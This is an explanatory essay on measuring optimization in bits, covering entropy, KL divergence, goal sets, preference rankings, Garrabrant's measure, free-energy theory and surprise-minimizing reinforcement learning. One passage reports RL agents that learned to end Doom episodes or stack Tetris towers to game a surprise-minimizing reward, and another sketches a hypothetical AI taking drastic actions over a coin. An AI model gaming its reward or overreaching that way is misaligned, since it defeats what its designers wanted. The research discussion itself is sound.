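Millidge and colleagues suggest that some human behavior fits the divergence objective better. Given one option that pays off 90% of the time and another that pays off 10% of the time, people often choose the second about 10% of the time, which is called *probability matching*. Matching wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, compared with 90% for always picking the better option. A divergence objective produces matching if its goal distribution gives the options those same probabilities. Millidge and colleagues account for a known pattern mathematically, but they present no new data to test their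 account against other explanations.

They also argue that keeping outcomes varied helps an agent learn about its environment, which may make up for the lost reward if the environment changes. That seems plausible, but variety is then a means to later success, and an agent that explores for that reason could have an ordinary utility function over the long run. The casino, in contrast, wants the order of its decks to vary as an end in itself.

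There is one more reading, on which the best courier's negative score is correct. Hafner and colleagues describe a method, *KL-regularized control*, whose target combines the reward with the way the system behaves when nobody controls it. In terms of the default distribution, q(x) is then proportional to p(x) × 2^(αu(x)), and the score becomes

D(p‖q) − D(p_a‖q) = α × (gain in expected utility) − D(p_a‖p)

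The last term subtracts the number of bits by which the controller moves the world away from the default. With a uniform default, which is q in the parcel example, this penalty equals the entropy reduction of 1.585 bits. If changing the odds really is that burdensome for the sender, the penalty exceeds the courier's benefit of 1 bit, so the sender should stay with the ordinary post. A sender who bears no such burden has no reason to subtract the penalty.

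Hafner and colleagues can also write plain expected reward as a divergence, but only by including the controller's behavior in the target distribution. The target then changes whenever the controller's policy changes, so it works poorly as a fixed goal.

### Bits or units of utility?

Cross-entropy ranks the parcel services correctly and comes in bits, but Matt MacDermott and his coauthors, who wanted a measure of optimization modeled on Shannon's measure of information, objected that these bits are units of utility under another name. Since H(p_a, q) = log₂ Z − α E[u], the number of bits by which one policy beats another is α times the difference in their expected utilities, and the sender's preferences don't determine α.

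With α = 1, going from a parcel that is always lost to one that is always on time lowers the cross-entropy by 2 bits. With α = 2, the goal distribution becomes (1/21, 4/21, 16/21), and the same improvement lowers it by 4 bits, although the sender's preferences and the courier's behavior are unchanged. Only ratios of utility differences are meaningful. Cross-entropy preserves these ratios (going from lost to on time always lowers it by twice as many bits as going from lost to late), but they can be calculated directly from the utilities.

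Changing α affects the divergence score more seriously, because it can even change the score's ranking. The best courier's score is α − 1.585 bits, which is −0.585 when α = 1 and +0.415 when α = 2. Perfect service therefore scores below doing nothing when α = 1 and above it when α = 2, though both goal distributions come from the same preferences.

This is easy to miss, as an exchange in the comments on Wentworth's post shows. A commenter, localdeity, imagined a world whose state takes 100 bits to record. He dislikes a random quarter of the states and likes the rest. Specifying one of the liked states still takes about 99.58 bits, so satisfying him completely narrows the range of states by only 0.42 bits, however strongly he feels. He took this as evidence against equating optimization with compression.

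Wentworth called this a feature, arguing that compression gives a sense in which a change is large or small, while utility alone does not, and that a person who likes three quarters of all possible worlds is easy to satisfy. That is a fair defense of the 0.42 bits, which measure how much of the state space remains. But the cross-entropy from his construction doesn't generally give 0.42 bits. If the liked states have utility 1 and the others 0, and all states are equally likely by default, then bringing about a liked state for certain raises expected utility by 0.25 and saves α/4 bits. This is 0.25 bits when α = 1 and 25 bits when α = 100.

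Another of localdeity's examples concerns effort. Ten heavy rocks must go into a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. Filling the top row and filling the bottom row reduce the number of possible arrangements equally, but lifting the rocks to the top takes more work. Wentworth answered that the energy spent on the rocks could have improved some other part of the world, so a full accounting would include what else that energy could have done. This may be right, but it means that we can't judge a task's difficulty from the bits for that task alone.

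The scaling objection is weaker if there is a principled way to choose α. In KL-regularized control, α sets the trade-off between utility and disturbance, so someone who knows how much utility a given disturbance is worth can choose it. If the goal is a distribution from the start, as with the card shuffler, there is no α to choose and a bit of divergence has its usual meaning. The objection applies to goals that start as utilities and are converted to distributions only to measure optimization in bits.

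MacDermott also noted that Wentworth's construction is close to the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist whose theory of *active inference* treats action as a way of making observations fit preferences. Friston often starts from a utility function and converts it into a distribution of preferred observations in the same exponential way. Wentworth had written in his post that Friston had probably said all this already.

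### Which distribution comes first

One could also measure a controller by D(q‖p_a), which averages over the goal distribution q instead of the distribution p_a of outcomes the controller produces. It is large when the controller rarely produces states that are common under q, whereas D(p_a‖q) is large when the controller often produces states that are rare under q.

Suppose a café takes deliveries in the morning and evening but is closed at midday. Its goal distribution gives 49% to morning, 49% to evening and 2% to midday. One driver comes in the morning 98% of the time, at midday 1% and in the evening 1%. Another is equally likely to come at any of the three times.

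| Driver | D(p_a‖q) | D(q‖p_a) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always in the morning | 0.91 bits | 2.28 bits |
| Any time, equally likely | 0.98 bits | 0.46 bits |

D(p_a‖q) slightly favors the morning driver, who hardly ever finds the café closed, and it penalizes the missing evening deliveries only slightly. D(q‖p_a) strongly favors the other driver, who delivers at both wanted times, although a third of that driver's deliveries arrive at midday.

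Hafner and colleagues use D(p_a‖q), which they call the *reverse KL* or *information projection*. One practical advantage is that it averages over what actually happens, so one can estimate it from samples of the system's behavior.

Each version is infinite when its second distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under its first. D(p_a‖q) is therefore infinite if the controller can produce a state that has zero probability under the goal. If the sender's goal distribution gave lost parcels a probability of exactly zero, the ordinary post would have infinite divergence, and so would a courier who lost one parcel in a million. The fall in divergence from the post to the courier would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. D(p_a‖q) stays finite if the goal distribution is built from finite utilities over finitely many states, because 2^(αu(x))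 is never zero.

D(q‖p_a) is infinite if the controller never produces some state that has nonzero probability under the goal. A goal built from finite utilities gives every state nonzero probability, so this version is infinite for any controller that eliminates a state, even the worst one. It is therefore infinite both for the courier who always delivers on time and for the one who loses everything.

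## What does measuring against a goal set or a ranking of outcomes add?

A goal distribution requires a probability for every state, which is more than most people could say about what they want. Ashby's η required only a list of the outcomes that count as success. With such a goal set, G, one can score a controller that always succeeds by how unlikely success would have been without it:

−log₂ p(G)

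If the owner of the uniform dial will accept 7 or 8, then p(G) = 1/4 and reliable success scores 2 bits. This measure equals the count log₂(N/M) when all configurations are equally likely, but it also works when they aren't. Controllers A and C both score 2 bits, while controller B leaves the dial at 1, so it fails and gets no credit. If the goal is a room between 24°C and 26°C, the thermostat that holds 40°C also fails, however steady it is.

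MacDermott and his coauthors reviewed scores of this kind in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), and the discussion below it used the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the owner thinks the room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot's success scores 11 bits. One commenter worried that the optimization would seem to vanish for someone who knew exactly what the robot would do, since the result wouldn't surprise them. But p is the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot, so becoming surer that it would have stayed messy raises the score. An experiment that sets up the same mess with and without the robot can replace the judgment about what would have happened.

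### The smallest change that guarantees success

The goal-set score is also a KL divergence, the smallest one compatible with certain success. To prove this, let p_G be the default restricted to G and rescaled, so that p_G(x) = p(x)/p(G) inside G and zero outside. Take any distribution p′ that always lands in G. Then

D(p′‖p) = Σ p′(x) log₂ [p′(x) / (p(G) p_G(x))] = −log₂ p(G) + D(p′‖p_G)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So D(p′‖p) is at least −log₂ p(G), and it reaches that minimum when p′ = p_G, that is, when p′ keeps the default's proportions among the successful outcomes.

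On the dial, controller C does exactly this for the goal {7, 8}, and its divergence from the default is 2 bits. Controller A's divergence is 3 bits, but the extra bit comes from choosing 8 over 7, which this owner didn't ask for. Measuring against a goal also ranks the watchman above the arsonist. If the goal is a house still standing at the end of the year, the watchman keeps his score of 0.0014 bits, while the arsonist fails despite a divergence of 10 bits.

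Most controllers succeed only some of the time. Let g be the default probability of success and s the achieved one. The least divergence that produces a success rate of s is

s log₂(s/g) + (1 − s) log₂[(1 − s)/(1 − g)]

A controller attains this bound by keeping the default's proportions both within G and among the failures. If g = 0.25 and the controller succeeds 90% of the time, the result is 0.9 × 1.848 − 0.1 × 2.907, or about 1.37 bits. Certain success would score 2 bits, so raising the success rate from 90% to 100% adds more than 0.6 bits.

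The formula measures how far a controller's success rate is from the default's in either direction, so a controller that fails more often than the default also gets a positive score. One that succeeds only 5% of the time gets about 0.21 bits, and one that never succeeds gets 0.42. The obvious fix is to add a minus sign whenever s is below g, which gives controller B −0.42 bits. This sign depends on having specified which outcomes are successes, because the mathematics alone doesn't supply it.

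A goal set still describes what someone wants only coarsely. With G = {7, 8}, 7 and 8 count as equally good, and 6 counts as just as bad as 1. Someone must also choose G before seeing the outcome, because a set chosen afterward can be made to include whatever happened.

### One goal set for every outcome

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided choosing a single cutoff by using a preference ordering. He sketched the idea in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His example was a Toyota Corolla, made of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any arrangements of those atoms are vehicles, and fewer still are as good as a Corolla. Even shuffling the parts of the air conditioner nearly always gives a worse car. To measure the optimization behind an outcome, he counts the states ranked at least as high, divides by the number of possible states, and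 takes the negative logarithm. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits.

If G_x is the set containing x and everything at least as good as x, the measure is

−log₂ p(G_x)

So each outcome has its own goal set, and the sets are nested. On the dial, G₈ is {8}, G₇ is {7, 8}, and so on down to G₁, which contains every position. By the proof above, an outcome's score is the least divergence from the default that would guarantee a result at least as good as that outcome.

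Yudkowsky weighted states equally or by some other measure. MacDermott and his coauthors used the default distribution instead, and averaged the score over the outcomes an action might produce. With a uniform default, position 8 scores 3 bits, position 7 scores 2, position 6 scores about 1.42, position 5 scores 1, and position 1 scores 0. Controller A therefore scores 3 bits, B 0, and C 2.5.

Measuring against a ranking also correctly scores improvements that had zero or negative entropy reduction. In the table, the eight positions count equally, and each value is the ranking score after the change minus the score before it.

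| Change to the dial | Entropy reduction | Change in ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be at 1, moved to 8 | 0 bits | +3 bits |
| Known to be at 1, moved to 5, 6, 7 or 8 with equal chance | −2 bits | +1.85 bits |
| Known to be at 8, moved to 1 | 0 bits | −3 bits |
| Equally likely at 5, 6, 7 or 8, moved to 1 | 2 bits | −1.85 bits |

The score depends on counting the positions equally. If the default were instead that the dial certainly stays at 1, every better position would have an infinite score, just as it had an infinite divergence.

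The same approach distinguishes the two thermostats. Suppose the owner ranks temperatures by how close they are to 25°C, and the unregulated room is equally likely to be at any temperature from −25°C to 75°C. Holding the room within half a degree of either 25°C or 40°C reduces entropy by 6.6 bits, but holding it near 25°C scores about 8.1 bits on average, while holding it near 40°C scores 1.7 bits.

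Yudkowsky described his score as the "negentropy" (negative entropy) of a system relative to a preference ordering. The score can rise without total physical entropy falling, as in the builders' closed chamber, because nobody's ranking depends on the waste heat. Yudkowsky argues that if people cared equally about every variable, including the state of the waste heat, the second law would rule out optimization.

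Awkwardly, doing nothing scores above zero on average. The uniform dial, left alone, averages about 1.09 bits because it sometimes ends up high in the ranking by luck. Subtracting this baseline gives B a score of −1.09 bits but doesn't change the order of the controllers' scores.

### Rare, difficult and good

The bits measure how rare an outcome this good would be. Commenters soon pointed out that a rare outcome isn't necessarily difficult to achieve. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks with an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two outputs qualify and the score is 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so the score is lower, but writing the song takes much more intelligence than printing ten million zeros.

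Yudkowsky replied that the printing task seems easy only because a person immediately sees the short program that solves it. For a solver that could only submit guesses and learn whether they were right, it would be the harder task. This is a reasonable defense of the score as a measure of rarity, but he also concedes that difficulty depends on the solver, which the score does not account for. He had already suggested in *Optimization* that intelligence is closer to optimization divided by the resources used.

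A low maximum score causes the opposite problem, because it can make a powerful optimizer look weak. A commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI could vaporize the coin and then enclose a star to power its search for evidence that the coin survived, and it would still score about 1 bit.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how good the outcome is. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and calls such an AI "not one to fear." A commenter attributed this to the problem rather than to a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit of optimization is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. Both points are right,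 but the commenter's depends on knowing the solutions' values as well as their ranks. A ranking alone isn't enough to tell whether the next hundred bits are worth having.

There was also a statistical objection to Yudkowsky's claim that the score can be used directly in Bayesian updating, so that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence of an optimizer. Evidence depends on how probable the outcome is both with and without an optimizer. If every optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

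Finally, the ranking applies to the state at a particular moment, which someone has to choose. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes that this is a free choice unless the process has a natural end. A dial that reaches 8 at noon and slips back to 1 by evening scores 3 bits if measured at noon and none if measured in the evening.

### When the result is a gamble

A ranking is enough to tell whether a single known outcome is an improvement, but averaging the score over uncertain outcomes is more questionable. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, illustrates the problem with three outcomes that are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One policy always produces the middle outcome, while another produces the best or the worst with equal probability.

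| Policy | Expected utility | Average ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Default | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |
| Even gamble on the extremes | 2 | 0.79 bits |

The ranking measure puts all three in exactly the wrong order. The gamble scores highest although its expected utility is below that of doing nothing.

This is because averaging −log₂ p(G_x) computes an expected utility with a new utility function. In the example, the new utilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes are 0, 0.58 and 1.58, so the step from middle to best is larger than the step from worst to middle, the opposite of the person's own preferences. On the dial, going from 7 to 8 adds a whole bit, while going from 1 to 2 adds only 0.19. A controller that leaves the dial at 8 half the time and at 1 the other half therefore scores 1.5 bits, more than one that always leaves it at 6.

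Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. Both of his posts say that probabilistic outcomes require a utility function, and that one should then calculate the fraction of possible *plans* with at least as high an expected utility as the chosen plan. This method respects the preferences, but it requires a probability measure over plans, which is harder to obtain than one over dial positions.

Alex Altair argues that optimization should be defined by orderings. In his view, something optimizes if it moves the state up an ordering, and utilities belong to the narrower topic of agents that choose between gambles. Natural selection, for instance, doesn't require comparing a 70% chance of one mutation with a 60% chance of a better one. This definition works well for processes whose outcomes we can observe, but it doesn't help someone who wants to compare two controllers with uncertain results.

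MacDermott and his coauthors tried to bring utilities into the ranking measure. They first measured each outcome's utility as its distance above the worst outcome, then asked what share of the default's expected utility came from outcomes at least as good as x. They rejected the idea because, they say, adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make the score arbitrarily low.

The sensitivity is real, but their formula doesn't behave quite that way. With utilities equal to the dial positions, position 8 accounts for 7 of the 28 units above the worst outcome, which gives 2 bits. If we add an impossible outcome with utility −1,000, every position is about a thousand units above the worst, so position 8 accounts for roughly an eighth of the total and scores almost 3 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the differences between the real outcomes matter less, and the score approaches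 the ranking measure it was supposed to improve on. The revised measure still ranks the coin flip between extremes above getting the middle outcome for certain.

### Six requirements and one formula

Instead of testing more formulas one at a time, *Optimisation Measures* lists what a utility-based measure ought to do:

- *Continuity*: the score changes smoothly with the distributions and the utilities.
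- *Invariance under positive scaling*: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- *Invariance under translation*: so does adding a constant to every utility.
- *Zero for unchanged expected utility*: a controller scores zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- *Strict monotonicity*: higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- *Convex-linearity*: if a coin flip decides which of two controllers runs, the score is the average of their two scores.

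A seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", is informal. It means that the measure should lead to insights that expected utility alone would not, as Shannon's information leads to insights that probability alone would not.

The first six leave almost no room for the seventh. Any achieved distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes. By convex-linearity, then, the score is an average of fixed numbers, v(x), one for each outcome:

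score = Σ p_a(x) v(x)

By strict monotonicity, v must rank gambles as u does. Together with continuity, this also makes v treat two gambles as equal whenever u does. Suppose the owner's utilities are the dial positions, so that 5 is exactly as good as a 4/7 chance of 8 and a 3/7 chance of 1. Then v(5) must lie 4/7 of the way from v(1) to v(8). The same argument applies to every position, so v is just u on another scale, v = au + b with a positive. Setting the default's score to zero determines b, which leaves

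score = a × (E_{p_a}[u] − E_p[u])

The two invariance requirements then require *a* to adjust to the units of *u*. For example, one can divide by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. Controller A then scores 0.5, B scores −0.5 and C scores 0.43. These scores are sensible, but they are expected utilities with a new zero and unit.

(The argument has to leave out people who are indifferent to everything. Shrinking someone's utilities toward zero may not change the score, by the scaling requirement, yet the score must be zero once the utilities are all equal, so it jumps.)

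MacDermott and his coauthors call the result moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets all six requirements. They don't claim a proof, because *a* could depend on *p* and *u* in a subtle and informative way. A commenter on the earlier post had suggested one natural candidate, dividing the gain in utility by the standard deviation of utility under the default. Controller A then improves on the default by 1.53 standard deviations and C by 1.31. This adds a comparison of the gain with the ordinary spread of results, but it still ranks any two controllers as expected utility does.

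Some plausible units fail this test. In 2012, Altair tentatively proposed a measure that corresponds here to dividing the gain by the absolute value of the default's expected utility. In the dial example, this gives controller A a score of 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. Adding 100 to every utility lowers the score to 0.03, even though the owner's preferences haven't changed.

Some readers questioned the requirements themselves. One commenter took maximizing income as the goal and compared taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, though the robbery may be harder. One reply suggested that perhaps only *useful* optimization deserves credit, so a difficult feat that gets you little of what you want isn't impressive in the relevant sense. This is another form of the earlier dispute about rarity and difficulty,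 which the six requirements settle by stipulation in favor of desirability.

### The least disturbance that does as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested dropping convex-linearity. His proposal, published in *Optimisation Measures*, starts from a measure of how far a distribution departs from the default, whether or not the change is good. The optimization achieved is the smallest departure that would have done at least as well. If a controller changes the world more than that, the excess is "wasted motion."

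The published version measures the departure by D(p‖p′) and minimizes it over every p′ whose expected utility is at least that of p_a. If expected utility falls, the score is instead the negative of the smallest divergence needed to get from the worse result back to something as good as the default.

The order of the arguments causes a problem for perfect controllers. No other distribution on the dial does as well as always landing on 8. That distribution gives positions 1 to 7 zero probability and the default does not, so D(p‖p′) is infinite. Controller A's score would be infinite even if the unattended dial reached 8 on 999 days out of 1,000. The definition in *Optimisation Measures* allows infinite values, but a measure is much less useful if it gives the same score to a perfect result that was rare by default and one that was nearly guaranteed.

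Reversing the arguments fixes this, because D(p′‖p) for always landing on 8 is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The following derivation of the reversed minimum does not come from *Optimisation Measures*. Let c be the expected utility that the controller achieved, and suppose it is above the default's but below the maximum. Define

p*(x) = p(x) × 2^(λu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) × 2^(λu(x))

and choose the positive number λ that gives p* an expected utility of exactly c. For any other distribution p′,

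D(p′‖p) = D(p′‖p*) + λE_{p′}[u] − log₂ Z

If p′ does at least as well as the controller, its expected utility is at least c. Since D(p′‖p*) is at least zero, D(p′‖p) is at least λc − log₂ Z, and p* attains that value. So among distributions that do at least this well, the one that diverges least from the default is p*, which tilts the default exponentially toward higher utility.

This is the same family of distributions as the target in KL-regularized control. The scaling objection arose there because someone has to choose α, but here the achieved expected utility determines λ. Multiplying all utilities by ten therefore divides λ by ten and leaves the number of bits unchanged.

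The result also includes the goal-set scores as special cases. If success has utility 1 and failure 0, tilting the default keeps the relative probabilities of outcomes within each group the same, so a 90% success rate against a default of 25% again gives 1.37 bits. As c approaches the highest possible utility, λ grows without limit and p* approaches the default restricted to the best outcomes. The score for guaranteeing one of the best outcomes is therefore −log₂ of their total default probability.

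The table compares the measures on the uniform dial, with utility equal to position. For controllers that do worse than the default, the last column gives the negative of the smallest disturbance that does at least as badly.

| Controller | D(p_a‖p) | Goal set {7, 8}, signed | Average ranking score | Garrabrant, as published | Garrabrant, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 8) | 3 | 2 | 3 | infinite | 3 |
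| B (always 1) | 3 | −0.42 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| C (7 or 8) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.91 | 1.62 |
| Default | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |

Controller C averages 7.5. A tilted distribution can match that average with 1.62 bits of divergence by landing on 8 about two thirds of the time and on lower positions the rest of the time. The other 0.38 bits of C's divergence come from never landing below 7, which an owner who cares only about the average doesn't need. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the reversed measure gives +0.12 bits to the certain middle outcome and −0.03 bits to the gamble, which is the right order.

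If a coin flip decides each day whether controller A runs or the dial stays as it is, the average position is 6.25 and the reversed score is about 0.45 bits, rather than the 1.5 bits that convex-linearity would give. Improvements over chance require little disturbance at first and a lot near the end. Individual outcomes have no scores to average, which is why MacDermott and his coauthors compare Garrabrant's measure to a notion of entropy without a notion of information.

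Reversing the arguments also makes the measure less continuous. Suppose the owner comes to like 7 more and more, until it is exactly as good as 8. Controller A scores 3 bits as long as the owner prefers 8 at all, but drops to 2 bits when the two are equal, because the set of best outcomes is then {7, 8}. The ranking measure has the same jump.

Both versions have a more practical weakness because they minimize over all distributions, including ones that no available action could produce. Suppose a controller can only leave the dial alone or turn it to 7. If it always chooses 7, the divergence from the default is 3 bits, but a tilted distribution could reach the same average with about 1 bit. Both versions count the other 2 bits as wasted, even though the controller could not have reached that average with a smaller divergence.

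## What do systems built to reduce entropy or match a goal distribution do?

The measures so far are used to score a result after it happens. Engineers can also use them as objectives, training a system to lower entropy or match a goal distribution and watching what it does. Some neuroscientists have proposed that brains already work this way.

### The dark room

According to Karl Friston's *free-energy principle*, organisms act to keep their *surprise* low. Surprise here means −log₂ of the probability that the organism's internal model assigns to a sensation, and free energy is an upper bound on it. One objection is that an animal could avoid nearly all surprise by staying in a dark, quiet room, yet animals explore and play. Friston, Thornton and Clark debate this objection as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012).

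Thornton, who speaks for information theory, poses a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often each raw sensation occurs, the dark room is the best place, and the principle predicts behavior that animals don't show. If animals may interpret sensations through any model, every behavior is unsurprising under some model, and the principle is true by definition.

Friston answers that the objection confuses two quantities. A dark room minimizes the entropy of the sensations alone, H(s), but the principle is about average surprise relative to the agent's model, which he writes H(s|m). In the terms used earlier, this is a cross-entropy, with the agent's model as the goal distribution.

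Suppose an animal's model gives 1% probability to being in a dark room and 33% each to being in woods, a meadow or on a riverbank. If it stays in the dark, its sensations have zero entropy, but its average surprise is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If it divides its time equally among the other three places, the entropy rises and the average surprise falls, both to about 1.6 bits. Friston points out that some cave animals do expect to be in the dark. If such an animal's model gives darkness 97% probability, its average surprise when it stays there is only 0.04 bits.

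This gives the first animal a reason to leave the dark room but not to keep moving, since standing in the meadow forever also yields 1.6 bits of surprise. Friston answers that an animal's model must include wandering, because evolution shaped it in a changing world. If the model covers sequences of places and assigns low probability to a month in one meadow, staying put becomes surprising too.

Thornton thinks this leaves too much open. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, all built to minimize surprise, each with its own way of assigning probabilities. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another expects images made of blobs, so it does nothing. A third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

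Friston replies that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that someone must first specify the robots' niche and the period to average over. For Friston, a system only has to keep its free energy low over time, since systems that do so last longer. He accepts that this is a tautology, like "the fittest survive". That criterion may be enough for organisms, but it isn't enough for camera robots, because the robot that lasts longest need not be the one that films the match well. A designer who wants good footage has to select for it directly.

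### Where active inference puts the preferences

Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020. Someone lying in a dark room gets hungry, but that hunger is highly predictable. They quote Colin Klein's remark that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it," and ask why minimizing prediction error should make anyone get up, even to eat.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that organisms predict favorable outcomes, such as a full belly, and hold some of these predictions with high *precision*, or confidence. Some of that precision is innate, and the rest comes from habit and social learning. Hunger violates the prediction of a full belly, and eating makes it come true.

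The reply works, but only by changing "prediction" to mean something that persists despite contrary evidence and so functions as a goal. An animal that has gone hungry for a week has every reason to expect more hunger, but under the theory it must keep predicting a full belly.

Active inference, the theory of action built on the free-energy principle, makes this explicit in its formula for choosing policies. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, give the standard form of this *expected free energy*, which the agent minimizes. Write p_π for the outcomes the agent predicts if it follows policy π, and q for its preferred outcomes. Then

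G(π) = H(p_π, q) − I(state; outcome) − N

The first term is the cross-entropy from predicted to preferred outcomes. The second is the information the agent expects to gain from outcomes about the hidden state of the world. N is the information it expects to gain about how the world works.

The cross-entropy contains a divergence, since H(p_π, q) = H(p_π) + D(p_π‖q). If the agent updates its beliefs exactly, the information about the state is H(p_π) − H(outcome|state). The two H(p_π) terms cancel:

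G(π) = D(p_π‖q) + H(outcome|state) − N

So an agent that observes the state perfectly and has nothing left to learn about the world minimizes exactly the divergence to its goal distribution. With the parcel sender's goal distribution of (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), it oddly ranks the ordinary post above the courier who always delivers on time, just as the divergence score does. The agent counts finding out what happened to a parcel sent by the unreliable ordinary post as a gain of 1.585 bits of information.

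*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* attributes the solution to the dark-room problem to the preferences in expected free energy, since a human doesn't expect to spend long periods in the dark, though a bat might. If q in the formula were uniform, the cross-entropy would be the same for every policy, so the preferences wouldn't affect which policy is chosen.

Information gain would remain, and Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that it is enough to make an animal leave the room, because minimizing prediction error over the long term requires curiosity. That explains why an animal would go outside the first time, but it is less clear why one that already knows its surroundings well would go out again.

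### Rewarding the familiar

The most direct test of entropy reduction without preferences came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents whose only reward was for reaching familiar states. They contrast this with active-inference methods that encode the task in a fixed prior.

At each step, SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning) fits a probability distribution to the states visited so far in the current episode and rewards the agent with the log-probability of the state it reaches next. If a dial read 4 in eight of the last ten readings and 1 in the other two, another 4 gives a reward of log₂ 0.8, or −0.32 bits, and another 1 gives −2.32 bits. If the counts were reversed, the rewards would be too. The average penalty is an upper bound on the entropy of the agent's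 states, and it equals that entropy when the fitted distribution is accurate. The agent also receives the fitted distribution as input, so it can learn to accept surprise now to reach more predictable states later.

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered by themselves:

- a small version of the game *Tetris*, four squares wide and ten high;
- two scenes from the shooting game *Doom*, *TakeCover* and *DefendTheLine*, in which enemies throw fireballs;
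- a haunted house with pursuing enemies and a safe room;
- a simulated humanoid sliding toward a cliff, standing on a moving treadmill or on a pedestal under bombardment, or learning to walk.

The experiments compared SMiRL with an "oracle" trained on the real task reward and with two novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND. The novelty-seeking methods reward an agent for reaching states it predicts badly. In *Tetris*, SMiRL matched the oracle, reaching near-perfect play with no deaths, while the novelty seekers built increasingly varied piles of blocks and got worse. SMiRL also learned to dodge fireballs, and it reduced the humanoid's falls on the cliff, treadmill and pedestal.

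Results like these can show whether training on an objective produces wanted behavior in a chosen environment, but they can't validate entropy reduction as a general measure of optimization, because Berseth and colleagues judged how well the agents played by counting deaths, damage and falls separately from entropy.

The estimated entropies, averaged over three runs, show where the method had something to work with. (Entropies of continuous variables can be negative.)

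| Environment | Random policy | RND | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tetris* | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| *TakeCover* | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| *DefendTheLine* | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| *Assault* (Atari) | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 |
| *Berzerk* (Atari) | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| *RiverRaid* (Atari) | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In the first three environments, random behavior produces nearly as much entropy as deliberate novelty seeking, and only skilled play lowers it. In *Berzerk*, SMiRL barely improves on random play, and in *RiverRaid* it ends up with more entropy than random play.

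### Why tidy boards won

Low entropy went with good play in *Tetris* because new pieces keep arriving in random order, so a neglected board passes through many configurations as it fills. A nearly empty board is one of the few patterns that an agent can keep returning to, which requires clearing rows. The humanoid at the cliff is similar, since it can tumble in many more ways than it can stand still.

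Berseth and colleagues showed that the reward does not inherently favor empty boards. They filled the agent's history in advance with board states that a user wanted, such as a solid box or a checkerboard, and the same algorithm then built approximations of those patterns. They present this as a simple form of imitation, but it also amounts to supplying a goal distribution through the agent's memory.

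Their appendix describes another intervention that matters more for interpreting the main results. The *Doom* agent initially learned to end each episode as soon as possible, because this returned it to a similar starting state. In *Tetris*, agents could do the same by quickly stacking pieces in a single tower. Berseth and colleagues therefore made the *Doom* player invulnerable during training and let a *Tetris* episode continue after the board reset. So losing quickly was a low-entropy strategy, and the agents learned to play well after the experimenters prevented it. In a separate check with fixed episode lengths, SMiRL still reduced the humanoid's falls on the cliff and pedestal, though it struggled on the treadmill.

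SMiRL also explores poorly on its own. It didn't reach the haunted house's safe room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places. It has been more useful as a supplement to a task reward, speeding up learning to walk and reducing falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) used it this way in simulated energy pricing and got steadier energy use, while the main reward still defined what the prices should achieve.

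### Butterflies and a maze

The dark room problem returns when the environment is static. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built two small environments to show the contrast. In one, butterflies move at random, and a surprise-minimizing agent learns to catch them because each catch removes a source of variation. In the other, a motionless maze, the same agent stands still. A surprise-maximizing agent finds the exit of the maze but avoids the butterflies.

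Their remedy was to let the agent choose the direction. Before each episode, a selection algorithm decides whether to reward low or high surprise, and afterward it scores the choice by

|H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states the agent visited and H_random is the entropy a random agent produces. If random behavior gives 10 bits, finishing at 6 and finishing at 14 both score 0.4. The score rewards control over entropy and ignores its direction, so it leads to the wanted behavior only if that behavior changes entropy more than its opposite does. In the larger butterfly world it does. In the smaller one, catching butterflies and avoiding them changed entropy by about the same amount.

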